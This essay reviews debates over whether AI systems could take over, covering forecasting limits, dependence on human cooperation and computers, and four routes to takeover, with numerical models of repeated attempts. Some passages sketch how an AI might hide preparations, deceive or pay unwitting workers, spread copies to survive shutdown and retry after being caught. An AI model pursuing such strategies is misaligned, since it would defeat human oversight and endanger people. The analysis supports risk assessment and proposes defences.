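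Speed also affects who benefits from adaptation. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can change an AI system within days, while laws and habits take months or years to change. An agent that needs to succeed only once may finish before anyone responds, as Pizarro did when he captured Atahualpa. In a longer contest, people would have time to learn, and they would have AI tools too. Grace suggests that much better advertising might soon meet much better resistance, and that superb AI prosecutors would face equally superb AI defence lawyers. Months-long contests in which both sides can change their methods would show whether an AI system's early lead grows or shrinks.

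### How far ahead skill can see

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, doubt that AI would have much advantage over people in long-term strategy, though they accept that it will surpass people in many technical fields. Their view counts against the common picture of a superintelligence out-planning humanity as a chess program out-plans its opponents. They claim that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the time horizon gets longer. For example, an advanced weather model predicts tomorrow's weather far better than a simple rule, such as assuming the average for the time of year, but it has little or no advantage for a date several months away.

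In systems like the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that errors double every three days (an invented figure) and that a forecast becomes useless once its error is 1,000 times as large as at the start. Since 1,000 is about 2<sup>10</sup>, this takes ten doublings, or 30 days. If better instruments measure the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely, the error needs ten more doublings to become just as large, so the forecast lasts about 60 days. Measuring a million times more precisely than at first extends it only to about 90. In general, the forecast lasts

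*T* = 3 × log<sub>2</sub>(*E* / *e*) days,

where *e* is the starting error and *E* is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate.

Greater precision extends forecasts much further in steadier systems. If a ship keeps to a straight course and the only error is in its measured speed, a navigator who measures the speed 1,000 times more precisely can predict its position 1,000 times further ahead. An AI agent's extra intelligence would therefore help enormously with some long forecasts and hardly at all with others. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) argues that limits of this kind remain at any scale, and that in general no agent can calculate exactly how far ahead it can predict. An agent could still estimate this roughly from how its past forecasts turned out.

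Nobody has measured how quickly errors in political forecasts double, and Barak and Edelman do not claim that societies are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. Their evidence about leadership comes from Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees and 0.6 for mayors. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about 3 standard deviations above average.

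This is weak evidence. Boards and voters choose leaders for many reasons, including charm and connections, so the scores do not show how well a much cleverer person would do the job. Chief executives of larger firms also scored higher than those of small firms, who were only 0.4 above average. And an AI system could differ from people far more than people differ from each other.

Barak and Edelman also expect long plans to be hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a 10 percent chance of ruining a plan, an untrained agent will complete about 35 percent of ten-step plans (0.9<sup>10</sup>) but only about 0.003 percent of hundred-step ones, so it would have few successes to learn from. Developers have made much more progress with training by reward since the essay appeared, when GPT-3 was a leading model, but they still cannot restart a society repeatedly so that an agent can practise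 taking it over.

An agent may also be able to predict a result without predicting the details. No one can predict Moscow's temperature on a particular day next year, but January will almost certainly be colder than July. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay raised another objection, that an AI system needs to find only one long-range plan that works.

### Steering without long forecasts

A stronger reply is that actors can often succeed without looking far ahead. A driver crossing a city cannot predict the traffic but still arrives by watching the road and changing route when needed.

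When errors double every three days, an agent that checks its situation and corrects its course once a month lets them grow about a thousandfold between corrections. Correcting every three days limits the growth to a doubling, and correcting daily limits it to 26 percent. Frequent correction can therefore make up for a great lack of precision, and a fast agent that never sleeps can correct its course very often.

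Even some sceptics of AI takeover make points that support this reply. Grace suggests that AI agents could have a substantial advantage over people with AI tools in strategic situations that change quickly. Heylighen describes how living things survive by seizing opportunities and avoiding dangers that no amount of intelligence could have predicted. Cortés did not need to foresee that a Spanish force would come to arrest him in order to defeat it and recruit the survivors.

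Steering works only if the agent has recent and accurate information, so local knowledge and false reports are problems here too. The agent must also still be able to change its decisions. Coup plotters can prepare for months and then call everything off, but not after they have announced on the radio that they are in charge. An AI agent's first openly hostile act would be similarly hard to take back, because people would start looking for the agent and shutting down its computers. Keeping options open also takes more work, since an agent with three possible plans has to prepare for all three, and somebody may notice any of the preparations.

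Limits to prediction are therefore a serious problem for a long plan in which every step has to go as expected, but much less so for an agent that collects money, access and allies whenever it can and decides later how to use them. Researchers could compare the two approaches by giving agents the same year-long goal in a changing market, providing some with better forecasts and letting others revise their plans more often.

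### Human help, money and trust

Facebook could write the software for Libra, but it could not launch the currency after regulators objected and its partners left. An AI agent would also need people's cooperation, at least until robots can build and repair things without human help. Trivedi and colleagues argue that even perfect prediction would not guarantee that cooperation. Arrangements between people last only while those involved accept them, and people who consider an arrangement illegitimate resist it, find ways around it or leave.

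But people can help with a plan without approving of it, or even knowing about it. The bankers who backed Clive in Bengal wanted to protect their own wealth, and a freelancer who does a job for an online client may never learn what it was for. Legitimacy matters most when an agent needs lasting support from many people who know what it is doing. Barak and Edelman also doubt that AI will be good at manipulation, because superior intelligence is little help to a person trying to take a bone from a dog. AI systems have since proved more persuasive than expert debaters in conversation, although most of the effect later faded.

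Grace argues that intelligence is only one of several things that help an actor gain power, along with money, allies, social standing, a reputation for trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's advantage comes from belonging to a society that has accumulated knowledge and lets its members use it. Within such a society, intelligence seems to bring only moderate rewards. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

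These earnings are weak evidence of what a large group of AI copies could achieve by working together, and Grace thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. But society might not give AI systems the same rights as people. A person without money can take a job, save the wages and start a business. If an AI system does the same job, its owner will usually keep the money. An AI system that cannot own property or sign a contract has to act through a person or company that can.

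Such a person may not be very hard to find. Luna, the agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, already hires staff and spends money because its owners let it. Grace also describes a world in which AI systems persuasively claim to be an oppressed minority, so there is a constant risk that people will willingly give them power. This obstacle would be much weaker if laws let AI systems own property, or if a growing number of companies had no person checking what the AI does with the money.

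It is harder to judge how much distrust would hold back an AI agent. Grace expects people to avoid using AI agents for sensitive work, even if the agents are somewhat better at it, because nobody can verify the agents' goals. People have also had decades of warnings about AI, whereas the Tlaxcalans could not have known how many Spaniards would follow Cortés. Japan's rulers were warned about the Spanish and Portuguese and acted on the warning, but they could bear to lose most of their trade with Europe. Companies that compete with each other may find it much harder to give up AI.

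### Computers that people run

When American contractors left Afghanistan, the Afghan air force lost the people who maintained its aircraft. An AI agent would be even more dependent on others, because it needs other people's computers and electricity to run at all.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an off switch works only if people recognise the danger in time, know which machines are involved, and can stop them without causing something worse. Shutting down one copy does not help much if others are running elsewhere. Independent backups and staff who still know how to do the work would help an organisation manage without the system.

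An AI agent's dependence on large data centres may not last. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If this continues, a task that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and slightly under $1,000 in ten. An agent that can run only in a few enormous data centres today could then run in many more places, and governments would find it much harder to monitor them all. People would also have much cheaper AI to help them search for the agent. Governments and companies could test part of this obstacle now by switching off an AI system in a hospital or bank for a day, with backups ready, to see whether the staff can manage without it.

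## What the cases show about AI takeover arguments

Several writers think obstacles like these would prevent an AI takeover, or at least make one much harder than proponents of the takeover argument expect. Others reply that a capable enough system would get around the obstacles, or that people would remove them for it. History gives some support to both sides, partly because AI systems could take over in several ways, some of which need far more human cooperation than others.

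### Shared culture and corporations

Many people argue that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent, and conclude that something more intelligent would dominate humans. Grace thinks that intelligence helped, but that people owe most of their power to sharing discoveries and building on them over generations. Someone twice as clever as everyone else today does not get technology twice as good, but may earn more and so buy a larger share of the technology that everyone uses.

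By the same reasoning, an AI system slightly more capable than one person would add only slightly more to the total than one person does. Building the atomic bomb took an enormous workforce, so nobody should expect such a system to build a better weapon alone. Grace allows for exceptions in fields where results depend on the best individuals. If no mathematician can prove a theorem, the first AI system to prove it has outdone all of humanity, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. This has begun to happen. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

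Karnofsky's argument from numbers is a good reply, because hundreds of millions of copies working together would be more like a society than an individual. They would also start with much of human culture, since they learn from human writing. Grace accepts that total capability matters. AI systems with a combined capability slightly above von Neumann's probably could not take over, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much AI labour there will be and how much of it will serve the systems' own goals.

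Grace also objects that the argument for AI takeover would wrongly imply that corporations should already have taken control of the world. A large corporation pursues goals that nobody knows how to match to everyone's interests, and it can do far more than any one person. Corporations do seek power and cause harm, but people have mostly kept them in check. Defenders of the argument can answer that corporations consist of people who may refuse orders, or that corporations are not clever or united enough to take over. But they then have to argue that AI systems are different in those respects.

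Critics of Grace's comparison between corporations and AI systems have some good arguments. A corporation cannot copy its best engineer, and its employees need food and clean air as much as everyone else does. The historical record is also less reassuring than the comparison suggests, because one corporation, the East India Company, took over a large part of India. The British government gradually tightened its control over the Company and took over its territories in 1858, which it could do because it had more power than the Company. If AI systems became more powerful than every government, nobody could do the same to them.

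### People with AI tools

Barak and Edelman argue against comparing AI systems with unaided people, because people will have AI tools too. They distinguish two kinds of system. Short-term AI does work that somebody can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. Long-term AI devises and follows strategies that last for years. To take over, a long-term system would have to beat people using the best short-term systems.

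Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and one staffed entirely by AI. If an AI adviser recommends selling a product at a loss to raise the firm's market share, the human executive can check whether it does. An AI chief executive would have a large advantage only if its best plans were too complicated to explain, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after working through an enormous number of replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that such plans work in the real world, which is much less predictable than chess. They also expect company boards to distrust an executive whose plans nobody can check.

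The Swedish army test scores they use, from research by Dal Bó and colleagues, also show that the best-paid occupations do not score highest.

| Occupation | Test score (standard deviations above average) | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 513 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
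| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Chief executives of large firms earned three times as much as doctors despite lower scores. Barak and Edelman think that firms paying this much would already have hired smarter executives if that helped. But doctors, unlike executives, have to pass years of exams, so the scores may mainly show how each profession selects its members.

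Chess is the obvious counterexample to the idea that people with AI tools can keep up with AI. For years, a person and a program playing together could beat a program alone, but a person improves the team only while they can contribute something the program lacks. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner had become useless by about 2013, though Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, was still defending such teams in 2017. Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that the human half is now presumably superfluous.

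How long this lasts outside chess may depend on how much time people have to respond. Grace compares people who can do fast mental arithmetic with people who need a calculator. Mental arithmetic helps when comparing prices in a shop, but hardly matters for a large financial decision, when anyone can take a minute to find a calculator. Similarly, people with AI tools might keep up with an AI system in a dispute that lasts months, but lose to it in a network attack that takes minutes.

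Barak and Edelman's argument also depends on people having tools they can rely on. If the tools are copies of the system that is trying to take over, or share its goals, they may be no help. Governments could reduce this risk by using systems from several developers and checking the systems' work with simpler programs, although different systems miss some of the same errors.

### Power that people grant

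In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in an essay that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They aim to separate intelligence into "distinct underlying concepts, capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. This definition is broader than the ability to get a wanted outcome when other people's actions also affect it, since it would include digging a canal in an empty desert. They think people and organisations will keep most of the control, and that much of people's future work will be controlling AI.

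The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar point in *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together, rather than from brilliant scheming. President Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, which gives its president a lot of authority.

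Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A better-designed Libra, for example, would still have needed permission from regulators. They add that these limits *should* lie outside the system, which makes the thesis partly a recommendation. They also think controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But in a footnote they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems.

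They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten expert debaters at changing people's opinions and professional canvassers at raising donations. These results make the prediction about persuasion less plausible, but they don't refute it, because giving a few more pence to charity is only a small sacrifice.

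In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan clarified which of their arguments apply to safety. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because companies need time to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. Attackers do not have to wait for any of this, so Kapoor and Narayanan base their argument about misuse on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They were discussing people who misuse AI, but an AI system acting against its owners would not have to wait either.

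The next day, they and several colleagues examined Google's announcement that AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticised Google for withholding the code and the instructions, which ran to thousands of lines. But they accepted that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the most detailed reply to the original essay. It argues that the speed of AI's impact depends on its boldest users, not its most cautious. The users that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies adopt their own newest systems quickly because they know how to use them and face little regulation. A takeover through one of these organisations would not depend on how fast hospitals or insurers adopt AI.

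The two sides also disagree about how much people use AI now. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12 percent of doctors said they used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on the essay, Narayanan notes that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure, because an official could get the formula for a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

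They also disagree about whether AI could be more intelligent than people in any useful sense. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it could be more intelligent than people who use AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true by definition, because it credits every improvement in AI to the people using it. Narayanan argues that most tasks are unlike chess, where people are limited mainly by how fast they can compute. In medical research, for example, the main limit is missing knowledge. Critics point to the prediction of protein structures, where people had stalled at about 40 percent accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. But predicting protein structures involves no opponent, so AlphaFold's success is weak evidence that AI could win a conflict.

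Narayanan and Kapoor are right that many strong actors failed because other people withheld something they needed. It is much less certain that people would keep withholding what an AI needed. Each Indian ruler who dealt with the East India Company had a good reason for dealing with it, but together they gave it most of what it needed to conquer them.

### Disabling people without governing them

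The American failures in Vietnam and Afghanistan are weak evidence that an AI system would fail if its only goal were to stop people from interfering, because that goal is close to one that brute force can achieve. Neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky and Soares assume that AI systems would try to govern people well. The failures would be stronger evidence if the system needed many people to keep working for it.

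But disabling people can be hard too. Iran's decentralised forces kept fighting in 2026 after the opening strikes killed the country's supreme leader. Humanity has no single leader, and its armed forces are divided among nearly 200 countries. An AI attacker might also have to spare the power stations and data centres it runs on. A disease would leave these intact but kill the people who maintain them.

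An AI system could also displace people by doing their work better and more cheaply. It would have to satisfy employers and customers, as Libra had to satisfy regulators, but it would not need the consent of the people who lost their jobs.

### How long an AI system would need people

MIRI suggests that AI systems could use the infrastructure people give them to build their own power supply and supply chains, but does not go into detail. In the fictional scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI system weakens humanity with an engineered disease, and people keep working until robots can replace them. If they are right, an AI system's need for people would delay a takeover but not prevent it.

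The delay would depend on what the system needed. It would need electricity constantly, and a gas-fired power station stops soon after its fuel supply does. Chips last longer. If a tenth of the system's working chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would still have 59 percent of them after five years (0.9<sup>5</sup>) and 35 percent after ten. It could keep running for years without a chip factory if it had power, cooling and someone or something to do repairs, but it would slowly lose computing power.

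To last indefinitely, an AI would need machines that could mine, build and repair everything it used, including the machines themselves. Nobody knows how soon such machines will exist. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry will adopt AI more slowly than offices, especially where this means building robots and refitting factories, but does not expect the delay to last long.

Until then, the system would need only some people, and it might pay, deceive or force them. China's government took grain from peasants by force but could not force them to grow more. Running a chip factory is much more like growing grain than handing it over, because the work takes skill and workers can do it badly on purpose. An AI system could watch factory workers more closely than Chinese officials watched the peasants. Even so, it would probably do better with well-paid workers who did not know what they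 were helping with.

### Differences between states and differences in intelligence

No war or conquest shows what happens when one side is far more intelligent than the other, since both sides were always human. Large organisations are a partial substitute for such a case. The US government and Gosplan could each put thousands of experts to work on a problem, and they still failed at some of their main goals. But they also thought slowly and were often divided.

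Differences between people are also too small to settle the question, although Grace doubts they are as small as some writers claim. The best chess players are rated about 2,000 Elo points above the worst. By rough guesses, amateurs are 400 to 2,800 points above a player who moves at random. If other abilities are similar, the range among people covers much of the distance from no skill to the highest human skill, yet the cleverest people do not run the world.

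Differences between species are much larger. Grace points out that elephants do not rule gnats, despite being far more intelligent. Humans have wiped out many large animals, often without meaning to, but have failed to get rid of rats and mosquitoes. Rats breed quickly, hide well and live on what people throw away. Humans are more like the large animals, because they breed slowly and depend on farms and power grids that are easy to find. But no large animal could understand what was happening to it and organise a defence.

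Comparisons between species therefore suggest that a very large gap in intelligence can be decisive, but they do not show how large it has to be. The failures of states count more heavily against the idea that a moderate lead would be enough, and they do not refute the idea that a very large one can be decisive.

### Four routes to takeover

AI systems could gain lasting control in at least four ways, and the historical cases bear on each of them differently.

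| Route | What it would take | Most relevant cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden force | Secrecy, then an attack that people cannot recover from | Pizarro at Cajamarca, de Soto's expedition, the 2026 war with Iran |
| Being handed power | Owners and officials who put AI in charge of important systems | Facebook's Libra, Tether, the shop run by Luna |
| A human faction | A group that wants AI's help and can defeat its rivals | Cortés and Tlaxcala, Plassey, coups, Afghan strongmen |
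| Gradual loss of human influence | Many separate decisions to rely on AI instead of people | Fordlandia's workers, the East India Company's growth |

Pizarro's capture of Atahualpa shows that sudden force can work against a much larger opponent if a single person or system controls everything. De Soto used the same method against many separate chiefdoms and failed. Today's world has many governments, as the chiefdoms did, but it relies on shared networks and software, which makes it more like the Inca empire in that respect. An AI system might therefore do enormous damage in a day without gaining control.

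Libra's failure is relevant to whether people would hand power to AI systems, because it shows that governments can stop a powerful newcomer when they recognize it early as a rival. Tether, by contrast, grew large while few politicians were paying attention. MIRI uses the example of a hospital to show the harm that taking power back later could do. If AI lets the hospital save 200 patients a week instead of 100, switching the AI off would lead to 100 more deaths a week.

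Even a small sacrifice can be hard to agree on. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. People objected to the cost and danger, and the government settled for a voluntary dimming of lights. Governments would try harder in an emergency, but only if they agreed that there was one.

An AI system that worked through a human faction, such as a government, a company or a group of army officers, would gain legal standing, weapons and people to act for it. The faction might believe throughout that it was in charge. About half of coup attempts succeed, although plotters mostly wait until their chances look good. A faction could also use an AI system for its own ends, as Afghan strongmen used the American army against their personal enemies, and then shut the system down.

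The Tlaxcalans could not get rid of the Spaniards, who kept arriving from across the Atlantic. An AI system would have a similar advantage if its copies were multiplying on computers that the faction did not control. This route needs much less capability than defeating all of humanity, because humans would do most of the fighting. That makes it one of the more worrying routes, and Kokotajlo's conquistadors are better precedents for it than for an attack by AI alone.

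The gradual route to AI takeover requires no attack, and possibly no AI system that seeks control. People have influence over companies and governments partly because those institutions need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. At Fordlandia, Ford gave in to the workers' demands over food because the plantation could not run without them. If machines could do the work, people would lose much of that influence, even if they kept the right to vote and protest.

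History offers little evidence about how far this could go, because every past ruler depended on other people. Corporations are the nearest comparison, and Grace finds it mildly reassuring that people have lived with them for so long. Narayanan worries more about "unchecked capitalism" than about superintelligence, and warns that some proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. A takeover of this kind would be slow enough for people to notice, but they might still fail to stop it, because no single step would look dangerous enough to justify giving up its benefits.

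### One attempt or many

The chance of a takeover also depends on how many attempts AI systems get. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose for illustration that a plan has ten steps, all of which have to work. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, the plan succeeds only 11 percent of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>). If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, the plan succeeds 60 percent of the time. A moderate improvement in reliability can therefore turn a plan that will probably fail into one that will probably work.

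Being able to retry failed steps makes a similar difference. If a system could retry any failed step once without anyone noticing, a step with an 80 percent chance would succeed 96 percent of the time, and the whole plan would succeed 66 percent of the time. If people noticed half of the failures and stopped the plan each time, each step would succeed 88 percent of the time and the whole plan only 28 percent.

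The same applies to whole attempts. If AI systems make 20 independent attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 percent. If each failure also has a 50 percent chance of ending all further attempts, because people find the cause and fix it everywhere, the first attempt still adds 5 percentage points. The second adds 2.4 (0.95 × 0.5 × 5), because it happens only if the first fails and people don't fix the cause everywhere. The third adds 1.1, and the total for all 20 is about 10 percent.

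| Chance that a failure ends all further attempts | Chance of at least one success in up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 6% |

Even a fairly unreliable response to failure helps a great deal, because it can prevent many later attempts. But no response can bring the total chance of takeover below the 5 percent chance that the first attempt succeeds. If that chance were 60 percent, a response that ended half of all sequences would still leave a 75 percent chance of takeover. Good responses are most valuable while AI systems' attempts are still likely to fail, and only better prevention can reduce the risk from the first attempt.

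Real attempts would not be independent. Suppose that half of all possible defences are so good that no attempt can succeed, while the other half let each attempt succeed 10 percent of the time. The average chance per attempt is still 5 percent, but the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 44 percent, compared with 64 percent if the attempts were independent. Later attempts could also be more likely to succeed, because AI systems may become more capable between attempts or learn from a failure faster than people do.

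Several of the conquerors succeeded only because they survived earlier failures. Cortés lost hundreds of men when he fled Tenochtitlan, but Tlaxcala took him in and he returned the next year. The East India Company lost battles to the Marathas and Mysore, but it could still pay for new soldiers with Bengal's taxes. People who catch an AI system attempting a takeover would have to find its other copies, its money and its human helpers. Otherwise the remaining copies could try again, knowing how the first one was caught.
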